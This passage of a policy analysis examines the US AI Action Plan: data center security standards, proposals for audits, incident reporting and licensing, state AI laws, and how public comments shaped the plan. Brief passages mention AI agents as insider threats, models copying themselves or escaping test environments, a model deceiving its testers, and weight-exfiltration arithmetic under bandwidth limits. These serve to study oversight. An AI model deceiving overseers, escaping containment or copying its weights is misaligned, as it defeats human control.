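The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) may also have influenced the plan through private conversations. *The Trump Administration's AI Action Plan*, its response to the plan's release, lists data center security among the priorities the plan took up and describes it as something IAPS had "talked a lot about privately". The response does not say with whom. If officials were involved, those conversations may have mattered more than IAPS's public submission, but outsiders cannot check this.

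### The first draft of a standard

In July 2026, a year after the plan, NIST held a two-day workshop on AI data center security with CAISI and a computing program from the Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department. The workshop announcement, NIST's *Securing AI Data Center*, links the work to the plan's call for standards. A draft of *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) followed on 27 July, and NIST took comments until 25 September.

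The draft compares AI data centers with scientific supercomputers, for which NIST already has security guidance, to find gaps. It identifies model theft as a major threat and treats AI agents as possible insider threats, since they can act on their own inside a company's systems. This resembles IAPS's concern about models that copy themselves. The remedies include hardware that keeps data encrypted during processing, human approval for critical actions, and continuous identity checks on users, devices and software.

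A simple measure for some high-security sites is to limit how fast data can leave. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. The time needed to copy it out is

time = size of the model ÷ speed of the outgoing connection

A thief would need about 13 minutes at 10 gigabits per second but 93 days at 1 megabit per second, which would give guards far longer to notice. A data center that only trains models could operate with a low limit, but one that serves customers has to send them the models' answers. At roughly four bytes per token, a connection of 100 megabits per second could carry about 3 million tokens of text a second, and a thief using all of it would need 22 hours.

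Even this would not stop distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains a cheaper imitation on the answers, without needing access to the weights. Guo and Tomlinson recommend logging queries and answers to catch suspicious patterns, but a patient attacker can be hard to distinguish from a customer who sends many queries.

The draft covers only the computing environment and leaves buildings, power and cooling, staff and the supply chain to a related effort. It presents its threat analysis as groundwork for later guidelines and does not use RAND's levels, so a company can't use it to show that it has reached SL4. By law, NIST's standards don't apply to national security systems unless the officials responsible for those systems agree, and the data centers in the plan's chapter are largely national security systems. The Defense Department and the intelligence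 agencies may be writing their own rules in secret.

Work outside the government has been more ambitious. The Institute for Security and Technology runs a task force to develop a standard for SL5 (*The Security Level 5 Taskforce*). The first revision of such a standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, came out in 2026. IFP has also gone beyond the SL4 pilot by publishing Nevo's essay *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, which proposes a national effort to reach SL5, the top level.

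NIST's draft is voluntary for private companies. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Wiley Rein, says that earlier voluntary NIST guidance became mandatory for many federal contractors, and that the final version of this draft might too. Companies would then have to secure their data centers to win government business. That would revive part of IFP's bargain, with federal contracts as the reward instead of fast permits.

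## Binding duties on AI developers

In March 2025 several safety groups asked for duties that would bind every leading developer, including outside audits, incident reports and disclosures about new models. The security conditions in federal contracts, by contrast, bind only companies that sell to the government. The plan imposes none of the proposed duties, but it includes a few of the ideas as voluntary arrangements, mostly for sharing information about cyberattacks, and omits the rest. It also puts financial pressure on states with strict AI laws, yet by December 2026 California, New York and Illinois had enacted versions of the dropped proposals.

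### From contract terms to licenses

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) called for "carefully targeted regulation", but few of its 26 recommendations would directly regulate AI developers. Its firmest proposals were conditions on federal contracts and land leases. A company with a state-of-the-art model would have to demonstrate robust safeguards against weapons of mass destruction to get a federal contract. A company that leased federal land would have to let intelligence agencies try to break into its systems. ARI wanted incident reporting to be voluntary and confidential, so that developers could tell policymakers about dangerous behavior by their models.

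ARI went further on whistleblowers, seeking to protect employees who report dangerous activities through proper channels, even when the activities are not clearly illegal. Whistleblower laws often protect only people who report a violation, and in 2025 very few laws covered how a company tests or contains an AI model. An engineer who reported a reckless experiment might therefore have had no protection. ARI modeled its proposal on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's program for handling safety allegations.

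In *CAIP Calls for Mandatory National Security Audits* (2025), the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), an advocacy group, called for compulsory independent security audits that would let security agencies verify the safety of leading models. According to its *AI Policy Weekly 67*, CAIP also wanted the government to recognize frontier AI as a critical infrastructure sector, so that it could gather data on cyber incidents, and to require developers to take part in emergency planning.

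A 2022 law directs the federal cybersecurity agency CISA to require companies in critical infrastructure sectors to report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours. The last proposal, adding AI to the list of those sectors, could bring developers under that duty without a new law on AI. But the duty would mainly cover break-ins and similar attacks, so a developer might not have to report that its model had deceived its testers.

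The Future of Life Institute (FLI) asked for much more and worded its requests to suit its audience. Its submission, written by a former longtime aide to Senate Majority Leader John Thune, opens with proposals to protect the presidency from an out-of-control AI. They include a moratorium on systems that might escape human control and a mandatory off-switch that would automatically halt any AI system that behaved dangerously. Only a person could restart it. The most capable systems would need a dead-man's switch, which stops a machine unless it keeps receiving permission to run.

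An ordinary off-switch works only if something detects the dangerous behavior, which a deceptive model might hide, whereas a dead-man's switch stops the system by default. Neither would stop a stolen copy running on somebody else's computers. To address this, FLI proposed putting a similar switch in the chips, which would stop working unless authorized servers kept renewing their licenses.

FLI also wanted NIST to define the incidents that companies must always report, such as unauthorized access to a model or its training data. Companies would have 72 hours to report critical incidents through a secure portal, describing the harm and their response. NIST writes standards and has no general power to compel companies, so Congress or another agency would have had to create the legal duty to report. FLI did propose working with Congress on a whistleblower program. Employees could use it to report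 signs of loss of control, negligence or "engineered social agendas", a phrase from Trump's January order.

ControlAI proposed a full regulator, independent of the Commerce Department and led by commissioners from both parties, with the power to shut down dangerous models. It would ban AI systems that surpass human intelligence in general tasks, escape their test environments or improve other AI systems. Developers would need a license to train any model using more than 10^25 operations, and data centers would need one if they could perform more than 10^17 operations a second. An H100 chip performs about 10^15 a second, so the second threshold works out at

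10^17 ÷ 10^15 = 100 chips

Many universities and small companies have 100 chips. Even at full theoretical speed, 100 chips would need 10^25 ÷ 10^17 = 10^8 seconds, or more than three years, to train a model large enough to need a training license. The data center license would therefore burden many organizations that pose little of the danger that concerned ControlAI.

METR, which tests models for dangerous capabilities, asked the government to prepare rules to apply if the risks grew. Under these rules, developers would report training runs above some threshold, accept outside oversight of their safety plans, and protect the most capable models at least against cybercrime groups and insiders. If tests suggested imminent danger, the government might review a much larger model before its developer trained it.

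### A deregulator's case for disclosure

The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) favored deregulation and voluntary AI standards, but it wanted a modified form of Biden's rule that would require companies developing potentially dangerous models to give the government information about them. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *CAIS AF Submits Recommendations in Response to Administration’s AI Action Plan RFI* also called for stronger reporting requirements, but in less detail than FAI.

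Biden's rule mainly applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. FAI wanted to replace this threshold with one based on capabilities, so that only models significantly ahead of the existing best would qualify. This would help because better training methods let developers build dangerous models with less computing. But the government might get its warning later, because a developer can estimate the amount of computing before training starts but can't measure a model's abilities until there is something to test.

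A developer would also have to know how capable the best existing models were. FAI proposed that AISI and the national laboratories create tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, then publish a running record of the top scores. Unreleased models would be hard to include.

The information would go to a new "AI Operations Center", which would monitor frontier AI around the clock under a senior member of the National Security Council staff. The government would collect the information under section 705 of the Defense Production Act, which lets the president demand information from industry, so FAI's disclosure rule would not have needed a new law. The plan's lack of legislative priorities may explain why it contains no audit law or licensing system, but not why it omits FAI's rule.

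The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) held to this position after the plan came out. In its response, it acknowledged that leading companies had been good about sharing information voluntarily, but argued that omitting or delaying it "shouldn't even be an option".

### What became voluntary and what disappeared

The plan's main information-sharing provision is an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC), led by the Department of Homeland Security with CAISI and the national cyber director's office. Industries such as banking and electricity already have similar centers. A member that detects an attack sends the technical details to the center, which warns other members. Through the AI-ISAC, a power company that found corrupted data in its forecasting model could alert other utilities before the same attacker reached them.

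According to the text in AGORA, the center's purpose is to promote sharing "across U.S. critical infrastructure sectors". FAI read this more generously, as a way for leading AI companies to report incidents promptly to the government. Developers might well join, but the plan does not mention them in connection with the center, and nothing requires them to report what their own models do.

The incident response chapter is also mainly about cybersecurity. CISA is to add AI to the playbooks that federal agencies follow when they are hacked, and agencies' security chiefs are to consult CAISI and their own AI officers. NIST and CAISI are to work with industry so that emergency teams have suitable standards and portable equipment. These preparations are useful, but they give the work to the people who respond to a failure rather than to AI developers.

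| Request | Made by | In the plan | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory audits by third parties | CAIP | Voluntary tests led by CAISI | Weakened |
| Mandatory incident reports within 72 hours | FLI | Voluntary sharing through the AI-ISAC | Weakened |
| Confidential channel for developers to report incidents | ARI | AI-ISAC aimed at critical infrastructure | Weakened |
| Emergency planning with developers | CAIP | Response standards and playbooks, no duty on developers | Weakened |
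| Disclosure of information about frontier models | FAI and Center for AI Safety Action Fund | Nothing | Dropped |
| Whistleblower protection or rewards | ARI and FLI | Nothing | Dropped |
| Weapons safeguards as a condition of federal contracts | ARI | Nothing on weapons | Dropped |
| Prepared rules for reporting and oversight | METR | Nothing | Dropped |
| Off-switches and a moratorium | FLI | Nothing | Dropped |
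| Licenses for developers and data centers | ControlAI | Nothing | Dropped |

ARI's proposal to make federal contracts depend on weapons safeguards is the most telling omission, because the plan already makes contracts for language models depend on freedom from ideological bias. The administration was evidently willing to set conditions on what it bought, and could have added the safeguards without asking Congress.

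ARI nevertheless counted incident response as a success. MacKenzie's *White House Releases AI Action Plan* listed it among the proposals that ARI had shared with the administration. The topic is the same, but ARI had described a channel for dangerous behavior by AI models, which is different from helping an agency recover from a hack. Researchers at IAPS also welcomed the information center, comparing the visibility it might offer to a "nervous system" for AI threats.

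### The case for waiting

The plan justifies light regulation by calling AI "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage". Alliance for the Future's *Response to a NSF/OSTP Request for Information* (2025) argued more fully for "permissionless" development, which it called key to the country's economy and security. In this view, requiring developers to get permission first is itself harmful because it delays useful work whose value nobody can predict.

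Voluntary measures have a practical advantage in speed. Agencies often need more than a year to write a binding rule, and METR found that the length of tasks AI systems could complete had grown more than 100-fold in five years. A rule that named particular tests could be out of date before it took effect. But voluntary programs can also be slow. The AI-ISAC was still under discussion seven months after the plan, and the binding policy on DNA screening took only about twice as long.

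Uncertainty is a better reason for caution, since companies could spend heavily on protection against the wrong danger. It counts most strongly against licensing. METR acknowledged that nobody could yet set a meaningful general limit on the harm an advanced system might do, so developers couldn't give a regulator proof of safety. The objection is weaker for reporting, which gives officials evidence about which dangers are real. Preparing rules in advance, as METR suggested, also avoids the choice between regulating on guesswork and drafting a law during an emergency.

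Legal duties are harder on small companies than on large ones, but most of the proposals targeted only the most capable or expensive models. METR wanted thresholds that would exclude the vast majority of domestic innovation. ControlAI's data center license shows that a badly chosen threshold can still apply much more widely than intended.

Competition is the main difficulty for the voluntary approach. METR quoted a Google DeepMind safety policy in which the company says that its measures will work for society only if other developers provide similar protection, and that whether it adopts them may depend on what the others do. Each company then has a reason to wait for the others. Voluntary reporting is also weak because a company with an embarrassing incident has the most to lose by disclosing it.

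Compulsory reports can be guarded and incomplete, which supports ARI's preference for a confidential channel. In aviation, operators must notify the government of accidents, while pilots can report close calls confidentially to a program run by NASA. A reporting system for AI could similarly require reports of serious incidents and invite confidential reports of less serious ones.

### Slow progress on information sharing

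In February 2026, Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, called the AI-ISAC the subject of an "ongoing policy dialogue" and did not know when it would be finished, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). Cybersecurity Dive reported that he wanted to take time to get the relationship with industry right.

By the autumn, the White House was focusing on a new AI task force. In *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, Geller (2026) noted that CISA had no visible role in it. That was a strange choice, because CISA belongs to the department that was supposed to lead the AI-ISAC. In *As the White House touts its AI task force*, Geller (2026) quoted experts who warned that the task force could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without CISA.

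On 12 November the task force discussed standards for AI developers and ways to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026). The plan had assigned much the same problem to the AI-ISAC sixteen months earlier. Companies had another reason for caution because a 2015 law that protects them from some lawsuits when they share information about cyberattacks was close to expiring.

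Meanwhile, CISA had led the writing of guidance for developers with the National Security Agency, published in October. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, called it the government's most detailed advice on securing the closed environments where developers test models. The agencies recommended independent testing and stronger barriers to keep models from escaping. The guidance is voluntary, whereas CAIP had wanted to require outside audits and ControlAI had wanted to ban escapes.

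The idea of designating AI as critical infrastructure also returned. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) describes an August report that proposed CISA as the lead agency for protecting models and data centers. Its supporters emphasized the federal services and tools that developers would receive, which is an easier case to make to the industry than CAIP's case for getting data from developers.

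Some groups came to see voluntary oversight as inadequate. In 2025, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) wanted a voluntary reporting system. Its *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026) called for "structured pre-deployment assurance" after the arrival of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities. ARI interpreted developers' new testing agreements as a sign that the companies recognized the limits of their own discretion, but a company might equally sign such an agreement to make a law seem unnecessary.

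The June 2026 executive order lets developers share models early with "trusted partners", but the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* points out that nobody has set criteria for choosing them. It proposes that NIST publish criteria and that federally funded research centers, such as MITRE's, act as outside assessors of the standards for testing frontier AI. This would restore a little of the independence CAIP wanted, but would not require developers to submit to outside assessment.

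### Pressure on states

States could impose the duties that the federal government declined to impose. Shortly before the plan came out, the Senate voted 99–1 against a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation. IAPP's *A look at stakeholder input for the White House AI action plan* found that several companies and industry groups wanted federal legislation ahead of a patchwork of state laws.

The plan takes a narrower approach by directing agencies with discretionary AI funding to consider a state's "regulatory climate" and to limit an award if the state's rules may hinder the award's effectiveness. It also directs the Federal Communications Commission to examine whether state AI laws interfere with the commission's work. The plan says the federal government should not interfere with states' "prudent laws" that don't unduly restrict innovation.

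Read literally, the funding clause would rarely affect a law on frontier developers. If a state won a grant to use AI in rural hospitals, a strict state rule on medical software might make the grant less effective, but a rule requiring large developers to report dangerous incidents would hardly affect the hospitals. The vague phrase "may hinder" could still discourage legislators, since they can't know how an agency will interpret it.

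In *Trump’s AI Action Plan Misses the Mark* (2025), the privacy group EPIC described the plan's funding clause as a partial revival of the failed moratorium. EPIC also objected to the plan's review of Federal Trade Commission cases, meant to remove theories of liability that unduly burden AI innovation. In *Seven Key Features of Trump’s AI Plan*, written for ARI, Nonnecke said the funding clause might penalize states for stronger transparency or safety rules. FAI supported federal monitoring but considered the clause a reasonable incentive against a patchwork of state rules.

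In December 2025 Trump went further and ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In March 2026 the White House sent Congress a legislative framework in which it recommended overriding state laws that unduly burden AI and advised against creating a new federal AI regulator.

### The dropped ideas in state law

California's SB 53 addresses whistleblower protection. As Tech Policy Press' *Stopping AI Harm Starts with Protecting Whistleblowers* described it while it was pending, the bill would prohibit retaliation against employees who reported catastrophic risks, defined as those likely to cause death, serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage. It would also require large developers to have an anonymous internal reporting system. Encode, an advocacy group, supported the bill. The law took effect in January 2026 and also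 requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days.

New York's RAISE Act sets the same 72-hour limit for incident reports that FLI had proposed. The Paypers, a payments news site, reported in November 2026 that the law takes effect on 1 January 2027 for frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, or at most 0.2% of a covered company's annual revenue, so the law may rely more on publicity than on punishment.

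Illinois came closest to adopting CAIP's first priority. Its SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. But CAIP wanted national security agencies to conduct the audits, and a state lacks access to the classified knowledge those agencies would bring.

Some developers now want binding federal rules too. ARI had cited Anthropic's 2024 essay *The Case for Targeted Regulation* in its submission, so the idea was not new to the industry. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined a law with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block risky training in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the proposal "regulatory capture", Axios reported. Large developers could bear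 such duties more easily than new rivals, but a revenue threshold like New York's would exempt many of those rivals.

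## How far the submissions shaped the plan

OSTP did not publish a record of which comments its drafters used, so any claim that a submission changed the plan needs indirect evidence: wording that only one submitter had used, a draft that changed after the comment arrived, testimony from the plan's drafters, or the lack of any other likely source for the idea. Most groups that took credit for parts of the plan pointed only to similarities between the plan and their submissions. The main drafter has since discussed his work at length, and by his account the comments had a real but modest influence.

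### How much a match can show

A match is good evidence of influence only if the idea would probably have been missing otherwise. Suppose someone starts with a 10% suspicion that a submission influenced a passage, and assumes that influence would certainly have produced a match. If the idea had a probability *p* of getting into the plan anyway, finding a match changes the suspicion to

0.10 ÷ (0.10 + 0.90 × *p*)

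The result is about 12%, hardly more than before, for a popular idea with an 80% chance of inclusion, and about 85% for an unusual idea with a 2% chance.

These percentages are invented, but many of the adopted requests were clearly popular ones. IFP, FAI and much of the industry wanted faster permits for data centers, and the Biden administration had already issued an executive order about putting them on federal land. The more unusual ideas mostly failed. Think tanks had proposed "Special Compute Zones", "conditional export controls" and an "AI Operations Center", and the plan uses none of these names. Their absence is weaker evidence about influence than their presence would have been, since a drafter may drop a name and keep the idea.

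### Dean Ball and the drafting

OSTP head Michael Kratsios, AI and crypto adviser David Sacks and national security adviser Marco Rubio signed the plan's introduction, which Chiang reproduces. Dean Ball, a senior policy adviser at OSTP, did most of the writing. On the podcast *Scaling Laws*, recorded on his last day at the White House that August, he discussed how he came to lead the drafting (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Ball, 2025). He gave a second long interview about a month later, in Statecraft's *How to Write the AI Action Plan*.

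Ball had close ties to two of the think tanks. He was affiliated with FAI before he joined the government and returned there afterwards as a senior fellow. The interviewer for Statecraft, an IFP publication, had played on a trivia team with him. These ties show that FAI and IFP had access to the drafter, but they make it harder to attribute the plan's contents to their submissions. If Ball already knew and shared FAI's ideas, its 15-page comment would have had little effect on the plan.

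He also brought his own ideas. In November 2024 he had published a roadmap for how a Trump administration could take AI safety seriously. He had written about AI in science and manufacturing too, and the plan has chapters on both. He told Statecraft that he had done most of the research for the plan before joining the White House.

The timing also limits how much the comments could have shaped the plan. Ball spent about four months in the job, so he must have started around April 2025, after the comment period had closed. By late April the draft was about 75% similar to the final version, so he had a few weeks at most to absorb more than ten thousand comments before most of the text was in place. IFP launched its searchable database on 29 April, too late to help with the first draft. OSTP colleagues may have read the comments earlier and passed on what they found, but none has given an account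 comparable to his.

Ball found many of the comments useful. He called their value "heavy-tailed", meaning that a few were worth far more than the rest. His main example was a set of specific, practical comments on power for data centers, which helped him learn the subject quickly. Others gave him perspectives he would never have considered, such as those of dairy farmers. He wanted to write a chapter on agriculture but did not find enough proposals he felt sure about.

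His praise for the comments on power is the best evidence that the submissions had any effect. The comments evidently taught him something, but it is hard to trace their influence to a particular action in the plan. He named no submitter. He also told Frazier and colleagues that the electrical grid was the one subject on which he wished the plan had been more specific, but that the ideas weren't ready.

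OSTP also turned down ideas from the comments that Ball considered great, to keep the plan short and focused. Someone at the White House may therefore have liked a proposal that the plan omits. But Ball could think of nothing he had cared deeply about and pushed for that was left out. A submitter's best chance was probably to propose something the drafter already wanted.

### What happened to the draft

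From May to July, Ball negotiated the text with the agencies that would have to carry it out. He sent each agency only the chapters that concerned it, so he ran between 20 and 40 separate negotiations at once. The Commerce Department saw almost everything because the plan mentions it so often. Offices inside the White House received the whole draft about a month before publication. Ball also used AI to simulate objections agencies might raise.

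Agencies could change an action's wording, scope or place in the plan, so a weak verb may reflect an agency's worry about staff or money rather than OSTP's opinion of the proposal. Ball merged the agencies' edits from many Word documents by hand, and those drafts would show when each passage changed. Without them, outsiders can only compare the March submissions with the July text.

The announcement of AISI's renaming and Executive Order 14292 both came before the plan's publication but after Ball had written most of it. Where their wording matches the plan's, OSTP's draft could have influenced them rather than the other way round.

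Ball's account helps explain the plan's hesitant wording on location verification. He told Statecraft that he wasn't technical enough to know what was feasible or whether the checks would create a security weakness, so he thought the government should explore them. The word "explore" seems to reflect real uncertainty, and wasn't necessarily a concession to Nvidia.

Ball also gave one clear example of a think-tank proposal he had considered and mostly rejected, IFP's idea of offering federal sites in return for stronger security. He took the security guarantees seriously and preferred IFP's version to others, but he didn't think a shortage of land was slowing construction. He also worried that a government landlord could write whatever it liked into a lease. IFP replied in an editor's note that the advantage of federal land was having a single authority for permits and approvals, not the land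 itself. The plan left the proposal out, but the Energy Department adopted a small part of it within seven weeks. According to IFP's note, on 8 September 2025 the department invited proposals for data centers at the Idaho National Laboratory and required each to include a security plan.

Ball limited the plan to actions that agencies could take with their existing powers and budgets. This explains why it adopted few requests for new laws or funding, but not why it omitted FAI's disclosure rule or IFP's lower chip limits, neither of which needed a new law.

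### Claims of credit

The day after the plan came out, the White House collected praise for it in *Wide Acclaim for President Trump’s Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025). Several of the companies and associations it quoted mentioned their own submissions. The Foundation for American Innovation and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy separately published responses comparing the plan with their earlier work.

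| Claimant | What it claimed | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation for American Innovation | Actions on scientific data, automated labs and focused research organizations are in line with its submission | Ball's own earlier work on AI and science |
| Institute for AI Policy and Strategy | The plan incorporates priorities from its submission "and other research" | CAISI's mandate for testing, the Chip Security Act for location checks |
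| Anthropic | Many recommendations reflect its submission | Several think tanks also asked for government testing and stronger export controls |
| Business Software Alliance | The plan advances its recommendations on AI skills, training and workforce data | Trump's April 2025 orders on AI education and skilled trades |
| National Association of Wholesaler-Distributors | The plan reflects several of its March recommendations | Unclear, since its quoted statement names none of them |

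In most of these claims, the organization was careful not to say that it had persuaded anyone. Anthropic, for example, described the "alignment" between its recommendations and the plan as evidence of a shared understanding. The General Catalyst Institute, part of a venture capital firm, said only that it had submitted views on behalf of startups and that the process had been inclusive.

The IAPS list covers six subjects: export controls, AI security research and information sharing, secure data centers, tests for dangerous capabilities, incident response, and AI for cyber defense. These subjects are so broad that many submitters could make the same claim. IAPS even counts the plan's weak sentence on location verification as a success.

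Everyone involved had a reason to see the submissions as having influenced the plan. Think tanks have to show donors that their work matters, and trade associations have to justify their members' fees. The White House benefited from appearing to have listened, and it chose which statements to reprint.

### The program to export American AI

FAI's most ambitious claim was that the plan's policies for exporting American technology "echo" recommendations its staff had made in "The Closing Window to Win". It pointed in particular to the "full-stack AI export packages" that the government would develop with groups of companies and support with its export promotion tools.

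A full-stack package contains everything a foreign customer needs to use AI. On the day the plan came out, Trump signed an order creating the program. According to Leicht's *Making American AI Export Promotion Work*, each package had to include chips and other hardware, data systems, AI models, security measures, and applications for uses such as health care or education. The government could help by bringing companies together, negotiating with foreign governments, and offering loans, guarantees or insurance. The order required the program to be in place by 21 October 2025.

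The claim establishes that FAI had published related ideas before the plan. But FAI quoted no passage from the paper that reappears in the plan, and the policy had other likely sources. The administration had abandoned the AI diffusion rule in May 2025, partly so that American companies could sell advanced chips to Gulf states, according to the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR). Companies also wanted foreign markets. OpenAI's submission called for looser controls on exports to democratic countries, according to PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want*. The administration had just dropped limits on exports and was negotiating large sales abroad, so it did not need a think tank's suggestion to promote exports.

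Ball's FAI connection makes it more plausible that he knew the paper, but he didn't mention it in either interview. The title doesn't help much in tracing the idea, because a shared phrase may come from a common author, a conversation or fashion. Leicht later used the phrase "closing window to win" in his own essay, and the Foundation for American Innovation's *An Allied World on the American AI Stack* (2026) also used it.

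Think tanks may have had more room to influence the export program after the plan, because the order left much of the program's design open. Leicht questioned why a package had to contain particular applications when many buyers didn't yet know which ones they needed. Foreign governments often want control over their own chips and data, but the program aims to make them long-term customers of American companies. IFP warned that countries such as Brazil, Indonesia and Nigeria might find such partnerships coercive and prefer to keep the option of working with China. It also thought the program had far too little money to support exports everywhere.

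The choice of countries could therefore be a better test of influence than the plan itself, because outside groups have proposed different ones. In a November 2025 comment to the Commerce Department, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD 2025) gave priority to "frontline democracies" whose technology could help the American military. FAI's 2026 paper favored treaty allies and important undecided countries in the Global South. If the department's choices closely matched one of these proposals, that would be stronger evidence of influence than a general agreement that America should export AI.

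### When companies wanted the same things

Many think tank proposals had corporate supporters. Google's submission called for federal investment in AI, balanced export controls, partnerships with the national laboratories, and federal rules to override state AI laws, according to Axios' *How tech is weighing in on Trump 2.0's AI stance* (2025). R Street also wanted to override state laws, and IAPS wanted a larger research role for the laboratories. When a company and a think tank make the same request, its adoption doesn't show which of them influenced the plan, if either did.

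The submissions' influence is easier to judge where think tanks and companies wanted different things. The plan offered faster permits without the security that IFP wanted in return, and it provided for voluntary testing instead of the compulsory audits that the Center for AI Policy wanted. Both results suited the industry, but they don't prove that the companies' submissions were decisive, because the administration's request for comments had already warned against burdening private companies.

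The industry did not get everything it wanted either. The plan's proposed controls on chipmaking parts could reduce American suppliers' sales in China, and its passage on state laws was much weaker than the federal override Google had requested.

### Copyright, immigration and bias

The clearest evidence against a simple count of comments is the plan's silence on copyright. The Institute for Progress found that about 95% of individual submissions concerned AI and copyright, many of them about the effects on artists. That is roughly

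9,313 × 0.95 ≈ 8,850 submissions

The great majority of the comments OSTP received opposed a right to train AI models on copyrighted work. Google and OpenAI had asked for that right under "fair use", the legal doctrine that permits some copying without permission. The plan adopted neither position.

The drafters can hardly have overlooked copyright, since Trump said in his speech at the plan's launch that enforcement should not go so far that it held back innovation, according to IAPP. His position was much closer to the companies' than to the artists', but the drafters left it out of the plan. IAPP thought they were avoiding controversial topics and fights in Congress. Copyright also fits badly into a list of actions for agencies, since courts decide what counts as fair use and only Congress can change the law.

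The request for immigration reform was a different kind of failure, because it came from a well-connected think tank and the government already had some of the powers needed to grant it. IFP devoted one of its submission's six areas to attracting and keeping foreign AI talent, and immigration reform was also a common request in its database of comments. In AGORA's copy of the plan, the chapter on workers is about Americans and includes AI training, tax-free reimbursement for employees' courses, and retraining for people who lose their jobs to AI.

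Visa policy then moved in the opposite direction. On 19 September 2025 Trump required employers to pay $100,000 for each new H-1B petition for a worker outside the country. The H-1B is the main temporary visa for skilled workers. The restriction was to last a year unless the president extended it. It did not cover the O-1 visa for people of extraordinary ability, so the most accomplished researchers still had another route. On the same day Trump created a "gold card", which offers residence to people who give the government $1 million, whereas IFP wanted the government to select people for their talent.

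IFP's request was therefore dropped and then contradicted. IFP's access to Ball did not help on a subject where the president and much of his coalition had strong views of their own.

Cato advised abandoning efforts against ideological bias. The plan's procurement rules did the opposite, for a similar reason. IAPP found that only a few organizations had prioritized "woke AI" in their comments, yet it became one of the plan's main themes. The demand to act against it had come from Trump's campaign and his party's platform. Ball shared that demand, and told Frazier and colleagues that worry about political bias was part of why he entered AI policy.

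The administration did limit its requirements to procurement. According to Ball, officials were not trying to control what a company's model could tell a private citizen, and wanted companies to explain how they handled questions of value. Developers could still sell other models to everyone else, which preserves some of the experimentation Cato wanted to protect. But Ball said the limit reflected what officials believed they had the power to do, and gave no sign that a submission had persuaded them.

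### Studies of the comments

*Whose Voice Counts?* (Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues, 2026) compared the topics raised in comments from individuals, academics and the private sector with those in the plan as a whole. It counted how often terms appeared and used topic modeling, in which software groups words that tend to appear together and treats each group as a subject. The words "grid", "power" and "permit", for instance, might form a topic about infrastructure. Individuals worried mainly about AI's effects on life, while other groups were more concerned with its development. The plan mostly reflected the private sector's concerns about security, policy and development.

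This supports the view that the plan resembled business submissions more than public ones, but it can't show that businesses caused the resemblance. A topic model may also group demands for compulsory audits with objections to them. Nearly all the individuals wrote about copyright, which the plan doesn't mention, and that alone would make them look poorly represented.

IAPP compared the plan with the 755 comments from organizations and academics, and sorted its actions into those that matched major trends in the comments and those that seemed to come from the administration. The first group included AI education, data center infrastructure, and cooperation between government and business. The second included the campaign against "woke AI" and the plan's emphasis on chip manufacturing, export controls and military AI, where it went further than the commenters. Besides copyright, the plan left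 out two common requests, a federal privacy law and safeguards for high-risk uses of AI. IAPP gave no counts for most of these trends, so the sorting depends on its judgment. *The People Have Spoken*, a Harvard working paper by Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, examined the submissions before the plan existed, so it could not test their influence.

Research on federal rulemaking gives a rough idea of what to expect. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) reviewed earlier studies and found mixed results. Some concluded that agencies respond to comments and that well-resourced businesses have disproportionate influence. Large computational studies found at best weak links between what commenters requested and what final rules contained. A study by Love of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023 found that in about two-thirds of the cases where an agency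 cited a comment, it made no accompanying change to the binding text.

Tran and colleagues also analyzed 2,664 comments on 40 federal requests and proposals related to AI. Among comments of equal length, those from universities and civil society groups cited more than twice as many sources as those from businesses. If evidence alone decided the outcome, those groups should have done better than businesses in the Action Plan, but Karakanta and colleagues did not find that pattern.

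An agency that makes a binding rule must consider the comments it receives, and it often explains its response to them in writing. OSTP had no such duty because it was writing an advisory plan. The submissions therefore had less legal weight than comments on an ordinary regulation, and their effect is harder to measure because there is less of a written record.
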